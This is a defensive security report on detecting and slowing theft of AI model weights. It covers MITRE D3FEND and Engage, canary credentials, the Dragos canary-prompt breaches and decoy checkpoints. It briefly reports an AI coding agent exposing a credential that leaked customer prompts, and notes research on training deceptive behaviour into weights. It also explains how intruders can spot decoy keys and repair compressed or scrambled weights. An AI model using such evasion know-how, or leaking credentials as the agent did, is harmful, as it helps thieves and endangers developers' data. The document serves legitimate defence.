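MITRE's list of digital artifacts has no entry for model weights, training jobs or model registries (the systems companies use to store and track versions of their models). The list appears to predate version 1.6.0, but the change log records no AI artifacts in that release or the one before it. By contrast, the list has more than 60 entries whose names begin with "OT", for operational technology, including one for a command to set the time.

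MITRE's *AI Artifacts* is an ATLAS entry in D3FEND about malicious models and data. It mentions that companies often keep such artifacts in model registries, so D3FEND's text already includes the term "model registries", but no D3FEND class represents them.

A team can use more general artifacts instead. A checkpoint is a File, and a model registry is roughly an Artifact Server. A training job is a Process rather than a Scheduled Job, which usually means a task that a computer starts at a set time, such as a nightly backup. These substitutes lead to sensible general defences, but they leave out what is distinctive about weights, such as the enormous size of the file and how few people need to move it off the network.

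The missing links between ATLAS entries and D3FEND techniques probably matter more than the missing classes. RAND has a checklist of 19 security controls for model weights, and most are ordinary measures that D3FEND can already describe. Encrypting the weights falls under File Encryption, restricting access by role under User Account Permissions, and checking the weights for alterations under File Hashing. A person can match these controls to D3FEND techniques in an afternoon, but software that starts from the ATLAS entry for collecting AI artifacts would find none of those techniques.

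### Three controls that the mapping finds poorly

**Limits on outbound bandwidth** would slow the theft of a checkpoint because the file is so large. If a serving cluster sends out a million tokens a second at about four bytes each, its output is about 4 megabytes a second, and the developer could set a limit near that level. An intruder who used a tenth of that limit unnoticed would need about 58 days to send 2 terabytes. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 would reduce the time to about two weeks but somewhat lower the quality of the stolen model.

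D3FEND has Outbound Traffic Filtering, which blocks unwanted traffic, and User Data Transfer Analysis, which looks for unusual transfers. A cap on the total outbound rate is arguably a kind of filtering, but a team that followed the links would have to think of it themselves. The closest entries also rely on separating good traffic from bad, while a cap works even if nobody recognises the stolen data.

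Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected program, and the program can prove which software it is running before it receives a decryption key. This could protect weights from a dishonest administrator or an intruder who controls the rest of the machine. RAND's checklist covers encryption of weights in storage and in transit but doesn't specifically mention encryption during use.

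D3FEND's Hardware-based Process Isolation covers part of the separation between programs, and its TPM Boot Integrity uses a security chip to check the software that starts a machine. MITRE's manual mapping links the first to protecting credentials and sandboxing programs, and the second to general advice on starting a computer safely. Neither link starts from theft from cloud storage or accelerator memory. D3FEND's artifact list also includes Enclave, but that word can mean either protected memory or a closed-off network, so the name alone doesn't show that the entry refers to protected memory.

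**Two-person approval** would directly block the intruder in the example, who has only one researcher's session. The US standards agency NIST calls this dual authorization. G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, which reproduces NIST's text, describes it as requiring two authorised people to approve an action before it goes ahead. NIST suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder.

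The closest D3FEND comes to a two-person rule is Access Mediation, which MITRE's *Isolate* defines as granting or denying specific requests. The definition recommends giving people as little access as they need, for a limited time, but does not require a second person. MITRE's *Semantic D3FEND Mappings to DISA Common Control Index (CCI)* (2022), which connects D3FEND to a US military list of security requirements, is no more specific. For a requirement to separate duties through access rights, it lists Local File Permissions and User Account Permissions. A team could set up both correctly and still let one person copy the checkpoint alone.

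Two-person approval works best for rare actions, such as copying a full checkpoint out of protected storage. Training jobs and serving machines load weights automatically at all hours, and a developer can't ask two people to approve every restart. Those machines would need other protection, and an intruder who knew about the approval rule would have good reason to target them first.

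## What does Engage ask a defender to do, and how did it grow out of Shield?

Before planting anything, a defender who follows Engage decides what the deception is for, how the intruder should react and when to stop. MITRE chose this order after its earlier framework, Shield, listed many techniques but gave little guidance on choosing among them.

### Shield, the earlier catalogue

Dark Reading's *MITRE Releases 'Shield' Active Defense Framework* (2020) reported that MITRE released Shield in August 2020. Shield had the same structure as ATT&CK but listed defenders' tactics and techniques instead of attackers'. Its eight tactics included Detect, Disrupt and Collect. According to Jacob's *Attivo Networks Covers 27 out of the 33 Defense Techniques* (2020), a report of a security company's announcement, Shield had 33 techniques and 190 use cases.

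*Getting Started with MITRE Shield* (Fowler, Hill and Sovern, 2020) describes a defender whose attackers steal logins from a computer's operating system. She looks up that ATT&CK technique in Shield and finds an "opportunity" to set a tripwire. She then finds a use case for planting false credentials and watching for attempts to use them, which leads her to Shield's Decoy Credentials technique.

This works for a defender who has already decided to detect intruders. But MITRE's *Decoy Credentials* lists the technique under seven of the eight tactics, so a defender who started from the false key would learn that it could serve almost any purpose. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Shield explains that the designers favoured techniques with several uses, so this breadth was partly deliberate. The designers planned to add "plays", which would combine techniques, but MITRE replaced Shield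 within about a year.

Shield also covered basic security such as logging, backups and training staff to report suspicious emails. Stanley Barr, Engage's chief scientist, told Eidson that the toolset was "too broad" and too hard for different users to apply. Calling its subject "active defense" may also have confused people, because the US Department of Defense's definition of the term includes counterattacks and Shield had none. Most of what is known about users' complaints comes from MITRE, so it's hard to say how common each one was.

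### The beta and version 1.0

MITRE released a beta of Engage in August 2021. According to SC Media, Engage kept much of Shield's information but used "approaches" and "activities" in place of "tactics" and "techniques", which people had confused with ATT&CK's terms. MITRE grouped the approaches and activities under goals, and added planning before an operation and analysis afterwards. It retired Shield on 18 October 2021, as its *Retiring Shield* (2021) had announced, and left an archive online.

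More than 100 stakeholders commented on the beta, according to Packet Storm's *MITRE Launches Engage Deception Framework*. New users in particular wanted something friendlier than a matrix, so MITRE launched version 1.0 on 2 March 2022 with a guidebook, a starter kit and worksheets. It also separated the study of the organisation's own weaknesses from the study of its attackers, and removed jargon such as "hotwash" (a review straight after an exercise), which had confused Europeans.

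### Goals, approaches and activities

The Engage matrix has five goals at the top, nine approaches below them, and activities below those. MITRE's *Starter Kit Contents* explains how the goals and approaches fit together, and CIRCL's *D3fend galaxy update for PR* reproduces MITRE's descriptions of the activities. The table gives one activity for each approach.

| Goal | Approach | Purpose | Example activity |
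|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Plan | Settle the aim and limits of the operation | Storyboarding: plan the events an intruder will see |
| Expose | Collect | Record what the intruder does | Network Monitoring: log traffic to and from a decoy |
| Expose | Detect | Notice the intruder | Lures: plant a false key |
| Affect | Prevent | Stop some or all of the attack | Isolation: cut a decoy machine off from real ones |
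| Affect | Direct | Steer the intruder towards or away from something | Security Controls: relax protection on one decoy folder |
| Affect | Disrupt | Make the attack harder | Network Manipulation: slow a large transfer |
| Elicit | Reassure | Make the decoys believable | Pocket Litter: fill a decoy laptop with old documents |
| Elicit | Motivate | Give the intruder a reason to continue | Introduced Vulnerabilities: leave a known flaw in a decoy server |
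| Understand | Analyze | Learn from the operation | After-Action Review: examine what worked |

Expose includes log monitoring only when the defender adds something deceptive, such as false credentials. MITRE's practical guide classes ordinary log monitoring as good security practice rather than adversary engagement.

Affect means making an attack harder or reducing what the attacker gains from it, and MITRE limits it to the defender's own network. Slowing a connection is especially useful against the theft of large files. In the invented theft, cutting the connection to a tenth of its speed would lengthen the transfer from four and a half hours to nearly two days.

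Elicit means getting intruders to reveal their tools and methods. MITRE reports doing this in nine operations of its own. Barr told SC Media in 2021 that most vendors focused on Expose and very few on Elicit.

### How an attack technique leads to a decoy

Engage links its activities to ATT&CK through the weaknesses that attackers reveal. Each entry in MITRE's *Mapping to ATT&CK* (2022) has three parts: what the attacker does, how this makes them vulnerable, and what the defender can do about it. For step 1 of the invented theft, the reasoning could go like this:

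1. **Technique:** the intruder searches files for keys (Credentials In Files).
2. **Weakness:** the intruder often can't tell whether a key works without trying it.
3. **Activity:** the defender plants a false key and watches for attempts to use it (Lures).

MITRE starts with observed behaviour because defenders who know little about an attacker often guess wrong about its next move. But the weaknesses are quite general. CIRCL's copy of the list numbers them only up to 32, while ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques, so a defender still has to work out the details for a particular key or file.

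### The ten steps

MITRE adapted its process from a chapter on military deception by Barton Whaley. Six of the ten steps come before the operation starts.

1. Assess the organisation's most valuable assets, its weaknesses and its likely attackers.
2. Set a specific, measurable objective and choose which attacker to plan for.
3. Decide how that attacker should react.
4. Decide what they should perceive.
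5. Choose the systems and files through which they will perceive it.
6. Define success and the conditions for stopping.
7. Run the operation.
8. Turn the raw data into useful intelligence.
9. Use that intelligence to update earlier assumptions and decisions.
10. Review what went well and badly.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because an intruder may believe a false key is real and still ignore it, perhaps because they already have a better one. In Barr's version, the defender asks what the intruder should do, then what they would have to think, and finally what they would have to see.

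In step 4, the defender also chooses whether to mislead intruders or confuse them. One convincing false key misleads an intruder into a particular mistake. A company that reveals that some of its checkpoints are fake makes intruders doubt all of them, including the real ones, but also puts intruders on their guard.

### Story, environment, monitoring and analysis

The story, which MITRE calls the "narrative", explains why the decoys exist and who supposedly uses them. It determines the choice of lures, which should provoke a particular reaction, and pocket litter, which only makes the setting believable. The two differ in the defender's intention, and MITRE admits that an intruder may well treat pocket litter as a lure.

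The environment is the set of systems where the deception takes place. Defenders can watch an intruder more safely in an isolated environment, but decoys placed among real systems are better for detecting one. MITRE warns against making a decoy so vulnerable and valuable that it looks like a trap, or so secure that the intruder gives up. Decoys need to be more convincing to fool insiders, who know the real systems. An outsider who broke in before the decoys appeared may also notice the change.

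Monitoring is partly a safety measure. If an intruder started to attack other organisations from a decoy server, for example, the defender would need to notice and stop the attack quickly. After monitoring, the defender analyses the records to produce information they can act on, such as a list of the intruder's tools.

Before the operation, the team agrees its "gating criteria", which are events that require an immediate pause or end. They can include:

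- the operation has achieved its objective,
- the risk has become unacceptable,
- the intruder may learn something the defender wants to hide, or
- the defender is no longer gaining anything useful.

MITRE wants technical staff, threat analysts, lawyers and managers to help set these conditions. MITRE's *Mission Essential Task List* (2022) adds an acceptable response time and a procedure for escalating problems. Written rules of engagement then set out what may happen in the environment and what staff must do if someone breaks a rule. To keep the deception secret, the team can end it by faking a server crash.

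All this can take a lot of paperwork. The guide describes eight roles and 17 planning tasks. lopes.id's *Pragmatic Adversary Engagement Framework* (2026) calls Engage "sometimes too bureaucratic", though it also says the framework has a lot of good ideas. The complaint is fair for something as simple as a false key, but MITRE says that one person can run an operation and that teams should adapt the template.

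### A one-page plan for the invented theft

The following plan is for a small security team. Its numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Decision |
|---|---|
| Objective | Detect an outsider with a researcher's stolen session before they copy the checkpoint, and cut off their access within ten minutes |
| Desired reaction | The intruder tries a false key at step 2 |
| Story | The researcher tested an unreleased model last spring and forgot to delete the configuration file, whose key still opens the model's storage |
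| Decoys | A false key that opens nothing (the lure), with an old script and test logs from the same dates (the pocket litter) |
| Monitoring | Any attempt to use the key alerts an engineer on duty, day or night, and records the time and internet address; a weekly test checks that the alert arrives |
| Response | The engineer revokes the session and every real key it could reach, and blocks access to the checkpoint; software does this if nobody responds within five minutes |
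| Stopping rule | End the operation at the first suspicious use of the key, if anyone copies the real checkpoint without approval, or if the false key turns out to open anything real |
| Measure of success | In at least eight of ten surprise tests, the alert comes before the tester reaches the checkpoint and the tester loses access within ten minutes; no more than one false alarm a quarter |

Under the plan, the defender evicts the intruder immediately because the intruder can reach the real weights. Ten minutes is too short to move most of the checkpoint out over a one-gigabit connection, but long enough if the intruder can copy it straight to another cloud account, so the developer should forbid such copies first.

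The team should also remove real keys from the researcher's files, because an intruder who finds five real keys and a false one may never try the false one.

The tests need people who don't know about the decoy, and even then they show only how well the plan works against colleagues. MITRE concedes in its guide that the effectiveness of an operation is "very difficult to measure", and suggests recording things like how long the intruder stayed and how many new tools the defender collected. Those figures suit an operation meant to gather intelligence, but they would be poor measures of whether the weights are safe, since an intruder could spend a week among the decoys and still leave with them. MITRE was much more confident in its launch statement, which claimed without a source that deception can halve the cost of a data breach.

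### The same false key in D3FEND and Engage

D3FEND classifies decoys by type, while Engage classifies them by purpose. In D3FEND, the false key is a Decoy User Credential, separate from a Decoy File or a Decoy Session Token. In Engage, all three could be Lures, or they could be Pocket Litter if the defender only wanted to make a machine look as if someone used it.

| Question about the false key | D3FEND | Engage |
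|---|---|---|
| What kind of object is it? | A decoy credential | One of many possible lures |
| Which attacks might it counter? | Attacks linked to credentials, inferred by software | Attacks that reveal a weakness it can exploit |
| Why plant it? | To deceive an attacker | To expose, affect or elicit, as the defender chooses |
| What happens after someone uses it? | MITRE suggests leading the intruder to a decoy environment | The team follows its agreed response and stopping rule |

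D3FEND is therefore more useful for finding the idea and describing it in terms that a vendor or a piece of software can use, while Engage is more useful when the team has to decide who will respond to an overnight alert. Neither explains how to create a cloud key that triggers an alert when someone uses it.

### Has MITRE revised Engage since 2022?

MITRE has extended Engage since 2022 but has not revised the matrix. MITRE's *The Engage Matrix* (2022) still lists version 1.0, last updated on 28 February 2022.

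The one substantial addition came in spring 2024, when MITRE mapped Engage to ATT&CK's techniques for mobile devices and industrial equipment, as Industrial Cyber reported in *New MITRE Engage mappings released for ATT&CK for ICS, ATT&CK for Mobile*. CIRCL's copy includes three weaknesses dated 28 March 2024. When ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, checked MITRE's data in February 2025, the latest change was from 1 April 2024.

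The planning process is probably still useful, because a defender still needs an objective and a stopping rule. Some of the practical advice is out of date. For example, MITRE's guide suggests writing fake documents with GPT-2, a 2019 language model far weaker than today's.

The links to ATT&CK are a bigger problem, because MITRE has reorganised that catalogue and added techniques since 2024. This matters little for the invented theft, whose five steps all use techniques older than Engage 1.0. For newer techniques, and for the attacks on AI systems in ATLAS, a team should start from the current catalogue entry and work out for itself what weakness the attacker reveals.

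## How does a planted credential expose an intruder?

A canary credential raises an alert at step 2 of the invented theft, even if nobody noticed the intruder reading the file that held it. But the alert doesn't stop the theft. The developer still has to work out which real session the intruder is using and cancel it before the intruder gets the checkpoint out.

### From creation to revocation

To make a canary key, a defender creates an identity, such as a user or role, in a cloud account and gives it no permissions. The key has to be one the provider recognises, because if an intruder tried a made-up string, the provider would reject it and the defender would never find out.

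hrbrmstr (2026), in *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, describes a simple version. hrbrmstr and Glenn Thorpe run a small fleet of honeypots, where they planted keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud. The keys belonged to a role called "legacyOwnerAccess", and a single policy denied that role every action. Thieves could still ask AWS which identity a key belonged to, because that request needs no permissions. The answer made the key look genuine, but it was all they got.

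The defender then puts a different key in each place an intruder is likely to look, and records which key went where. If 50 researchers' home directories all contain the same key, an alert shows only that somebody has read one of the 50.

When the intruder tries the key, the provider refuses the request and writes a log record. In the invented theft, the record might look like this:

| Field | Invented value | What the developer learns |
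|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 | When the intruder tried the key |
| Identity | The role behind canary key 17 | The key came from one researcher's configuration file |
| Action | List storage | The intruder is looking for data |
| Result | Denied | The key opened nothing |
| Internet address | A rented server | What to search for in other logs |
| Client software | A script written in Go | A clue to the intruder's tools |

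A rule sends an alert for any record that contains the planted credential's identity. The identity is also the most useful field, because it shows which researcher's files the intruder has read. The address can mislead. In one campaign hrbrmstr saw, the machines that tried the keys had different addresses from those that stole them. A developer who only blocked the address in the alert could leave the stolen session open.

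Revoking the researcher's session and real keys, as the one-page plan calls for, can be disruptive. On AWS, an administrator can block all of a role's sessions that started before a chosen time. This shuts out the intruder, but colleagues and programs using the same role also lose access until they log in again.

### Where delay enters

The first delay is the time an intruder waits before trying the key. In two cases that hrbrmstr describes, the thieves tried it after ten seconds. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an experiment in which a security company deliberately leaked working AWS keys. Attackers first tried to explore what the keys opened after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest, including the time they needed to find the keys. An intruder who never tries the stolen key sets off no alarm.

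After the attempt, the provider has to deliver the log record, the alert has to reach somebody, and that person or a program has to act. Suppose the record takes three minutes to arrive and the alert takes one more. The engineer on duty is asleep, so software takes over after five minutes, and the revocation takes another minute to work. The total is ten minutes, the limit in the one-page plan for the invented theft. If the provider delivered its logs only once an hour, the intruder could gain almost another hour, enough to send out more than a fifth of the checkpoint at one gigabit per second. A team should therefore measure its own log delay before relying on a ten-minute response.

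Scripts leave defenders less time to respond, because they can try every key they find within seconds. If one of the other keys is real, the intruder gets into the storage at about the same time as the false key raises the alarm.

### Where to put the key

The lists of files that thieves search for are a good guide to where to plant credentials. hrbrmstr recorded one that includes AWS's standard credentials file, many versions of `.env` (a file in which programs often keep passwords and settings), and the configuration files of AI coding tools such as Cursor and Aider. This thief was scanning web servers from outside, but an intruder with a researcher's session could look for the same files.

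| Place | What to plant for steps 1 and 2 | Likely cause of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Home directory | A key in the AWS credentials file, under a name such as "checkpoint-archive" | The researcher picks the wrong name from the file |
| Notebook (a document that mixes code and results) | A key in a disabled line of an old experiment | A colleague copies the line and runs it |
| Build system (machines that assemble and test code) | A key among the settings that each job receives | A test tries every key it can find |
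| Secret store (a service that gives keys to approved programs) | An entry that appears to open old checkpoints | An administrator checks all the entries |

The AWS credentials file can hold several keys, one of which is the default. If the canary were the default, the researcher's own programs would trigger it constantly.

The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes a free build-system tool by Alessandro Brucato of Tracebit, a company that sells decoys. The tool plants canary AWS keys and SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) in credential files, job settings and the memory of the program running the job. It is meant to catch malicious code that gets into a build and collects any secrets it can reach.

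A false entry in a secret store can trigger two warnings, one when somebody reads it and another when they try the key it contains. The first comes earlier but is less reliable, because administrators also have legitimate reasons to read entries.

On servers that run AI models, the valuable secrets are often keys for model providers, and Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes that these aren't always kept in standard places. A canary on such a server should resemble the keys the server uses. An AI developer that sells access to its own models could issue canary keys itself and set its service to report any attempt to use them.

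A planted key is much more useful if it appears to give access that the intruder needs. The intruder in the example needs access to the checkpoint storage, so they have good reason to try a false storage key but could ignore a false payroll password left in the same directory.

A false key is less likely to expose an intruder when there are real keys nearby. Suppose the intruder finds four real storage keys and one canary, tries them in random order and stops at the first that works. The canary raises an alarm only if the intruder tries it first, which has a one in five chance. Planting four more canaries raises the chance to five in nine. Removing the four real keys works better still, because the intruder then has to try the canary or find another way in. A company could also issue all real access through short-lived sessions, so that any permanent storage key in a file is false. But an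 intruder who learned of this policy would know which keys to avoid.

### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose a company's systems produce 10 million harmless events a day. A detector that wrongly flags 0.01% of them would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. If the company also has 200 decoys, and somebody touches each one by accident once every ten years, the decoys would raise 20 false alarms a year.

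If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the detector creates 250 hours of work a day, enough to occupy 31 people full time, while the decoys create five hours a year.

Most of the decoy alarms would still be false. If one real intruder a year touched a decoy, one alarm in 21 would be genuine, or just under 5%. If the detector caught the same intruder, about one of its alarms in 365,000 would be genuine. One in 21 is good enough for the company to treat every decoy alarm as a break-in until somebody shows otherwise. Automatic revocation is also tolerable at that rate, because about 20 times a year a mistake would force some people to log in again. Doing the same for the detector's alarms would cancel sessions 1,000 times a day, which is too often to allow.

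This calculation leaves out thefts that touch no decoy. If ten intruders break in and only four try a false key, the decoys miss the other six, however few false alarms they produce. The detector at least examines events from all ten, so the calculation supports using decoys alongside the detector rather than in place of it. An analyst can also use a decoy alarm to decide which of the day's 1,000 other alarms to read first, starting with those from the same researcher's account.

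### Stolen keys tried within ten seconds

hrbrmstr's honeypots served `.env` files that seemed to contain cloud keys, and Tracebit's service sent an alert whenever somebody used one. On 29 August 2026, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys. Ten seconds later it sent 19 requests to Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs AI models for customers, and AWS refused them all. On 3 September a machine in Brussels took one set and made one request to Bedrock, again after ten seconds and again without success.

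The thief used six machines over six days and collected 52 sets of keys. To avoid notice, the thief switched between at least 43 false identities in each run, including those of AI companies' web crawlers. Every request was for the cheapest model in Amazon's Nova family. hrbrmstr suggests the thief may have been checking keys before selling them, looking for free computing, or finding out what else the keys gave access to.

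The Brussels theft shows the advantage of an alarm that doesn't depend on the machine holding the key. Use of the canary key triggered an alert even though the honeypots' own logs had no trace of that visitor and their last entry was from 20 minutes before the theft.

The ten-second figure comes from only two occasions, and some of hrbrmstr's totals don't agree. The post gives a total of 25 refused requests but also describes another thief who sent 34 in one second, nearly all of which failed. A bigger limitation is that the thief was automated and collected keys in bulk from servers that gave them to anyone who asked. The case shows that some attackers try keys without checking them first, but a patient team that had broken into an AI developer might behave very differently.

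### Two million prompts with secrets inside

In the second case, attackers had broken into companies' systems. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the security company Dragos put canary tokens in two million AI prompts and found breaches at three inference providers, which are companies that run AI models for customers. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) dates the work to between July and November 2026, and the earliest breach to mid-July.

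Each of Dragos's canary prompts contained web links and credentials that appeared in no other prompt, so Dragos could trace any use of them to that prompt, the model, the route and the privacy setting. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the AWS keys were real but belonged to empty accounts with full logging.

In the largest breach, attackers stole every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys. Some of these keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos inferred that the attackers were copying traffic as it arrived. This inference is reasonable, but neither Dragos nor the provider has publicly confirmed the cause.

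The attackers' next steps closely resembled the invented theft. They tried some keys within hours, listed storage, and searched AWS's two services for storing secrets. They also tried to create keys for Bedrock and add users of their own, so that they could get back in later. They made tens of thousands of requests in total. A defender can record much more of this behaviour with an empty account than with a role that refuses everything, but has to make sure an intruder can't use the account to run up a bill or attack somebody else.

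None of the three providers knew about the breaches until Dragos told them. Dragos also found that somebody had used secrets from two of the providers together, from a single rented server, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both. Each provider would have struggled to discover this alone.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such providers, describes its response in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It removed three providers and stopped listing 125 services as eligible for "Zero Data Retention", a setting under which providers are not supposed to store prompts. It also began adapting Dragos's method for continuous use. Neither company has named the providers, so the three that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos found.

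A decoy credential placed in data is copied along with it, including into copies that the owner doesn't know about. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an intruder downloaded samples of prompts that Together AI, an inference provider, had kept for testing. An AI coding agent had exposed the credential that protected them. The samples included five decoy credentials from security researchers.

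Dragos's case is stronger evidence than hrbrmstr's that canary keys can reveal a break-in the victim has missed. But the attackers stole prompts, not weights, and Dragos could count only the thieves who used what they found. The largest breach involved roughly one prompt in 10,000. Dragos needed so many keys because it didn't know where a thief might be, whereas a developer protecting one checkpoint knows where an intruder has to go.

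### How canary credentials fail

Secret scanners are probably the biggest source of false alarms. These programs search code and files for exposed keys, and many try each key to see if it works. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports finding 221,303 working credentials in public datasets. A similar scan inside a company could set off every canary it reached. If it ran each night and tried all 200 decoys from the earlier example, the company would get 73,000 false alarms a year instead of 20.

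The company could tell its alert system to ignore the scanner, but then an intruder who took over the scanner could try keys without raising an alert. It's safer to give the scanner a list of canaries to skip. The list should contain hashes (short codes computed from the keys) so that it doesn't reveal the keys themselves. It still needs protection, because an intruder who found it could check whether a stolen key was a canary.

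A planted link is easier to trigger than a planted key. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, said that its security monitoring had collected web addresses from some prompts and opened some of them automatically, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). A visit to a planted link therefore shows that the prompt has been read, but the reader may have been a security program. Dragos had clearer evidence of human readers in another case. Somebody posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it in a prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

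Curious staff cause false alarms too. A key labelled "unreleased model weights" may tempt a colleague to try it. A duller label, such as the name of an old backup job, would tempt fewer colleagues and still interest an intruder looking for storage.

An alert is useless if nobody answers it. It may go to a shared mailbox that nobody reads at night, or to an engineer who left last year. Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore real ones, so the team should fix the cause of each false alarm instead of only closing the alert.

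Decoys also go stale. A configuration file for a project that ended three years ago may no longer interest an intruder. More seriously, someone tidying up the cloud account may delete the unused role behind a canary. The key and its alarm then stop working, but the file looks the same. The weekly test in the one-page plan would catch this.

Finally, some intruders can recognise a canary from its issuer, so hrbrmstr's claim that a thief can't tell a canary key from a real one isn't always true. A modern AWS key's identifier encodes its account number, which anyone can decode without contacting AWS. An intruder with a list of accounts that decoy companies use could reject those keys without trying them. Even without a list, a key from an unfamiliar account would stand out beside four from the developer's own account.

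The developer can avoid this by creating the canary in an account that it already uses for ordinary work. A wrongly configured role there could give access to real resources, so the team should also test regularly that the key still gives no access. Names also need care, because an intruder may see them. hrbrmstr's policy had "DenyAll" in its name, which AWS included in the message refusing each request. The alert was already being sent by then, but an intruder who read the message would know to be more careful with the next key.

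## Can a decoy checkpoint or model server reveal weight theft in progress?

A decoy checkpoint can reveal a theft in progress if the intruder reads it before they finish copying the real one. The alert has to come from the developer's own storage, because a file that contacts its owner when somebody loads it usually does so after the theft is over, and files in the safer model formats can't do so at all. Decoy model servers on the open internet receive hundreds of thousands of requests, but few visitors seem to want weights.

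### An alert from the storage

The simplest decoy checkpoint needs no special code, because the alert comes from the cloud provider's logs, as it does with a canary credential. The developer has to check that this logging is on, because AWS, for example, doesn't record reads of individual stored files by default.

Alerts on listing are harder to set up, because one request returns the names of everything in a storage area, including the real checkpoints. To catch the intruder at step 3 of the invented theft, the decoy needs its own storage area that no legitimate user has reason to list.

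A decoy also gives earlier warning if the intruder copies it before the real checkpoint. Suppose the two are stored side by side and the intruder copies one at a time at one gigabit per second. The developer gets an alert within minutes if the decoy goes first, but if the real checkpoint does, the alert comes almost four and a half hours later, when the theft is complete. Many storage services list files alphabetically, and a simple script copies them in that order, so giving the decoy a name near the start of the alphabet is an easy way to make it more likely to be copied first. A person choosing by hand may instead pick whichever file looks newest.

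### Files that report back

NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a beaconing file for models. It relies on pickle, a format for saving objects from the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can include any code. Normally this is a danger, since a malicious model can take over the machine that loads it, but NVIDIA used it for defence:

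1. The defender gets a unique internet name from Thinkst, a company that provides canary tokens.
2. A script adds a little code to the model file that looks up this name.
3. The defender leaves the file in storage, somewhere authorised users are unlikely to open it.
4. A thief downloads the file and loads it. The code looks up the name, and the model then works normally.
5. The lookup reaches Thinkst, which alerts the defender.

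A name lookup often gets through a firewall that blocks other connections. But it usually arrives via an internet provider's server, so the alert may show only roughly where the thief is.

NVIDIA itself prefers a safer format called safetensors, which stores the weights and a description of their layout. Loading a safetensors file doesn't run any code from it, so the file can't send a beacon. If a developer keeps its real checkpoints in safetensors, a decoy saved as a pickle would stand out. Even with pickle, a thief can inspect the instructions without running them, and since early 2025 the widely used training software PyTorch has by default blocked arbitrary code in pickle files from running.

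Whatever the format, a leading state group would probably load the model on a machine with no outside connection as a matter of routine. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes training deceptive behaviour into weights, similarly notes that published weights send nothing back to their developers.

Beacons also alert defenders late, because the thief normally has to copy the file before loading it. They could still reveal a theft that the storage logs missed, such as when someone copies an entire backup, but running code on somebody else's machine raises legal problems. NVIDIA's claim that canary models "require no maintenance or overhead" is overstated, since somebody has to test the alert and keep the decoy looking current.

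### Making the decoy believable

An intruder can judge a decoy's name, size and neighbouring files from a directory listing. To check its contents, they have to read part of the file, which sets off the alert. A developer who only wants an alarm should therefore spend most of their effort making the listing convincing.

| Feature | What could look wrong | What the developer can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
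| Name | It doesn't match the names of real training runs | Follow the usual pattern | Colleagues may mistake the decoy for a real checkpoint |
| Size | A trillion 16-bit parameters can't fit in 2 gigabytes | Store the full 2 terabytes | About $46 a month, at 2.3 cents per gigabyte |
| Neighbouring files | There are no settings or training logs | Adapt files from an old run | A few hours' work, and a risk of revealing real design details |
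| Access history | Nobody has read the file since its creation | Have an approved program read it regularly | The alert must ignore that program, so an intruder who controls it can read the decoy unnoticed |
| Output | The model produces nonsense | Use a working model | The thief gets a working model |

The file in NVIDIA's sample code, `super_secret_model.pkl`, is a good example of a name to avoid.

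Random numbers are the safest contents for a decoy checkpoint, because a thief would gain nothing from them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) used random weights as a baseline in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Even after training on a billion tokens, the random model scored 25.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%.

A decoy filled with uniformly random bytes is easy to recognise, though, because a compression program can't shrink it at all. Real weights cluster around zero, so they compress somewhat. Numbers drawn from a bell curve with the same spread as a real layer would pass this check. The decoy would still fail once somebody ran the model, but by then the thief would have copied the whole file and the alert would have gone off hours earlier.

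An older model used as a decoy produces sensible output, but it gives the thief something useful and perhaps some clues about its successor. The developer loses nothing if the model is already public, but the thief may recognise it by comparing it with the public copy.

A weakened version of the current model is probably the worst choice of decoy, because the thief may be able to repair it. Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters so heavily that it lost information, then retrained it on a tiny fraction of the original amount of text. Its MMLU score recovered to 54.9%, against the original's 56.5%. They didn't test deliberate sabotage, but their result is a good reason not to rely on sabotage.

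Scrambling the weights is risky too. Brown and colleagues studied a defence that keeps rotating a model's internal weights without changing its behaviour. They showed that a thief could undo much of the rotation. They got one layer working again in tens of training steps, although relearning the whole model was much harder.

*Fool's Gold* describes a defence that trains a model to give false information after an attacker removes the model's safety training. A developer could adapt this to make a decoy that chats normally but gives wrong answers on dangerous subjects. Such a decoy would take much more work than making one from random numbers, and it makes sense only if the aim is to waste the thief's time after the theft.

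### Is there time to respond?

A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection speed gives the time it takes to send. The last two columns show how much of the real checkpoint the intruder would have stolen if they started copying it when they accessed the decoy.

| Connection speed | Time to send 2 terabytes | Gone after 10 minutes | Gone after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
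| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 0.4% | 2% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 4% | 23% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 38% | All of it |

The ten-minute response in the one-page plan works well for the two slower connections. At 10 gigabits per second, an engineer who takes half an hour to wake up and log in is too late, so software has to cut the connection. Stopping a transfer at 38% is still worthwhile if part of a model is far less valuable than all of it, as Brown and colleagues assume.

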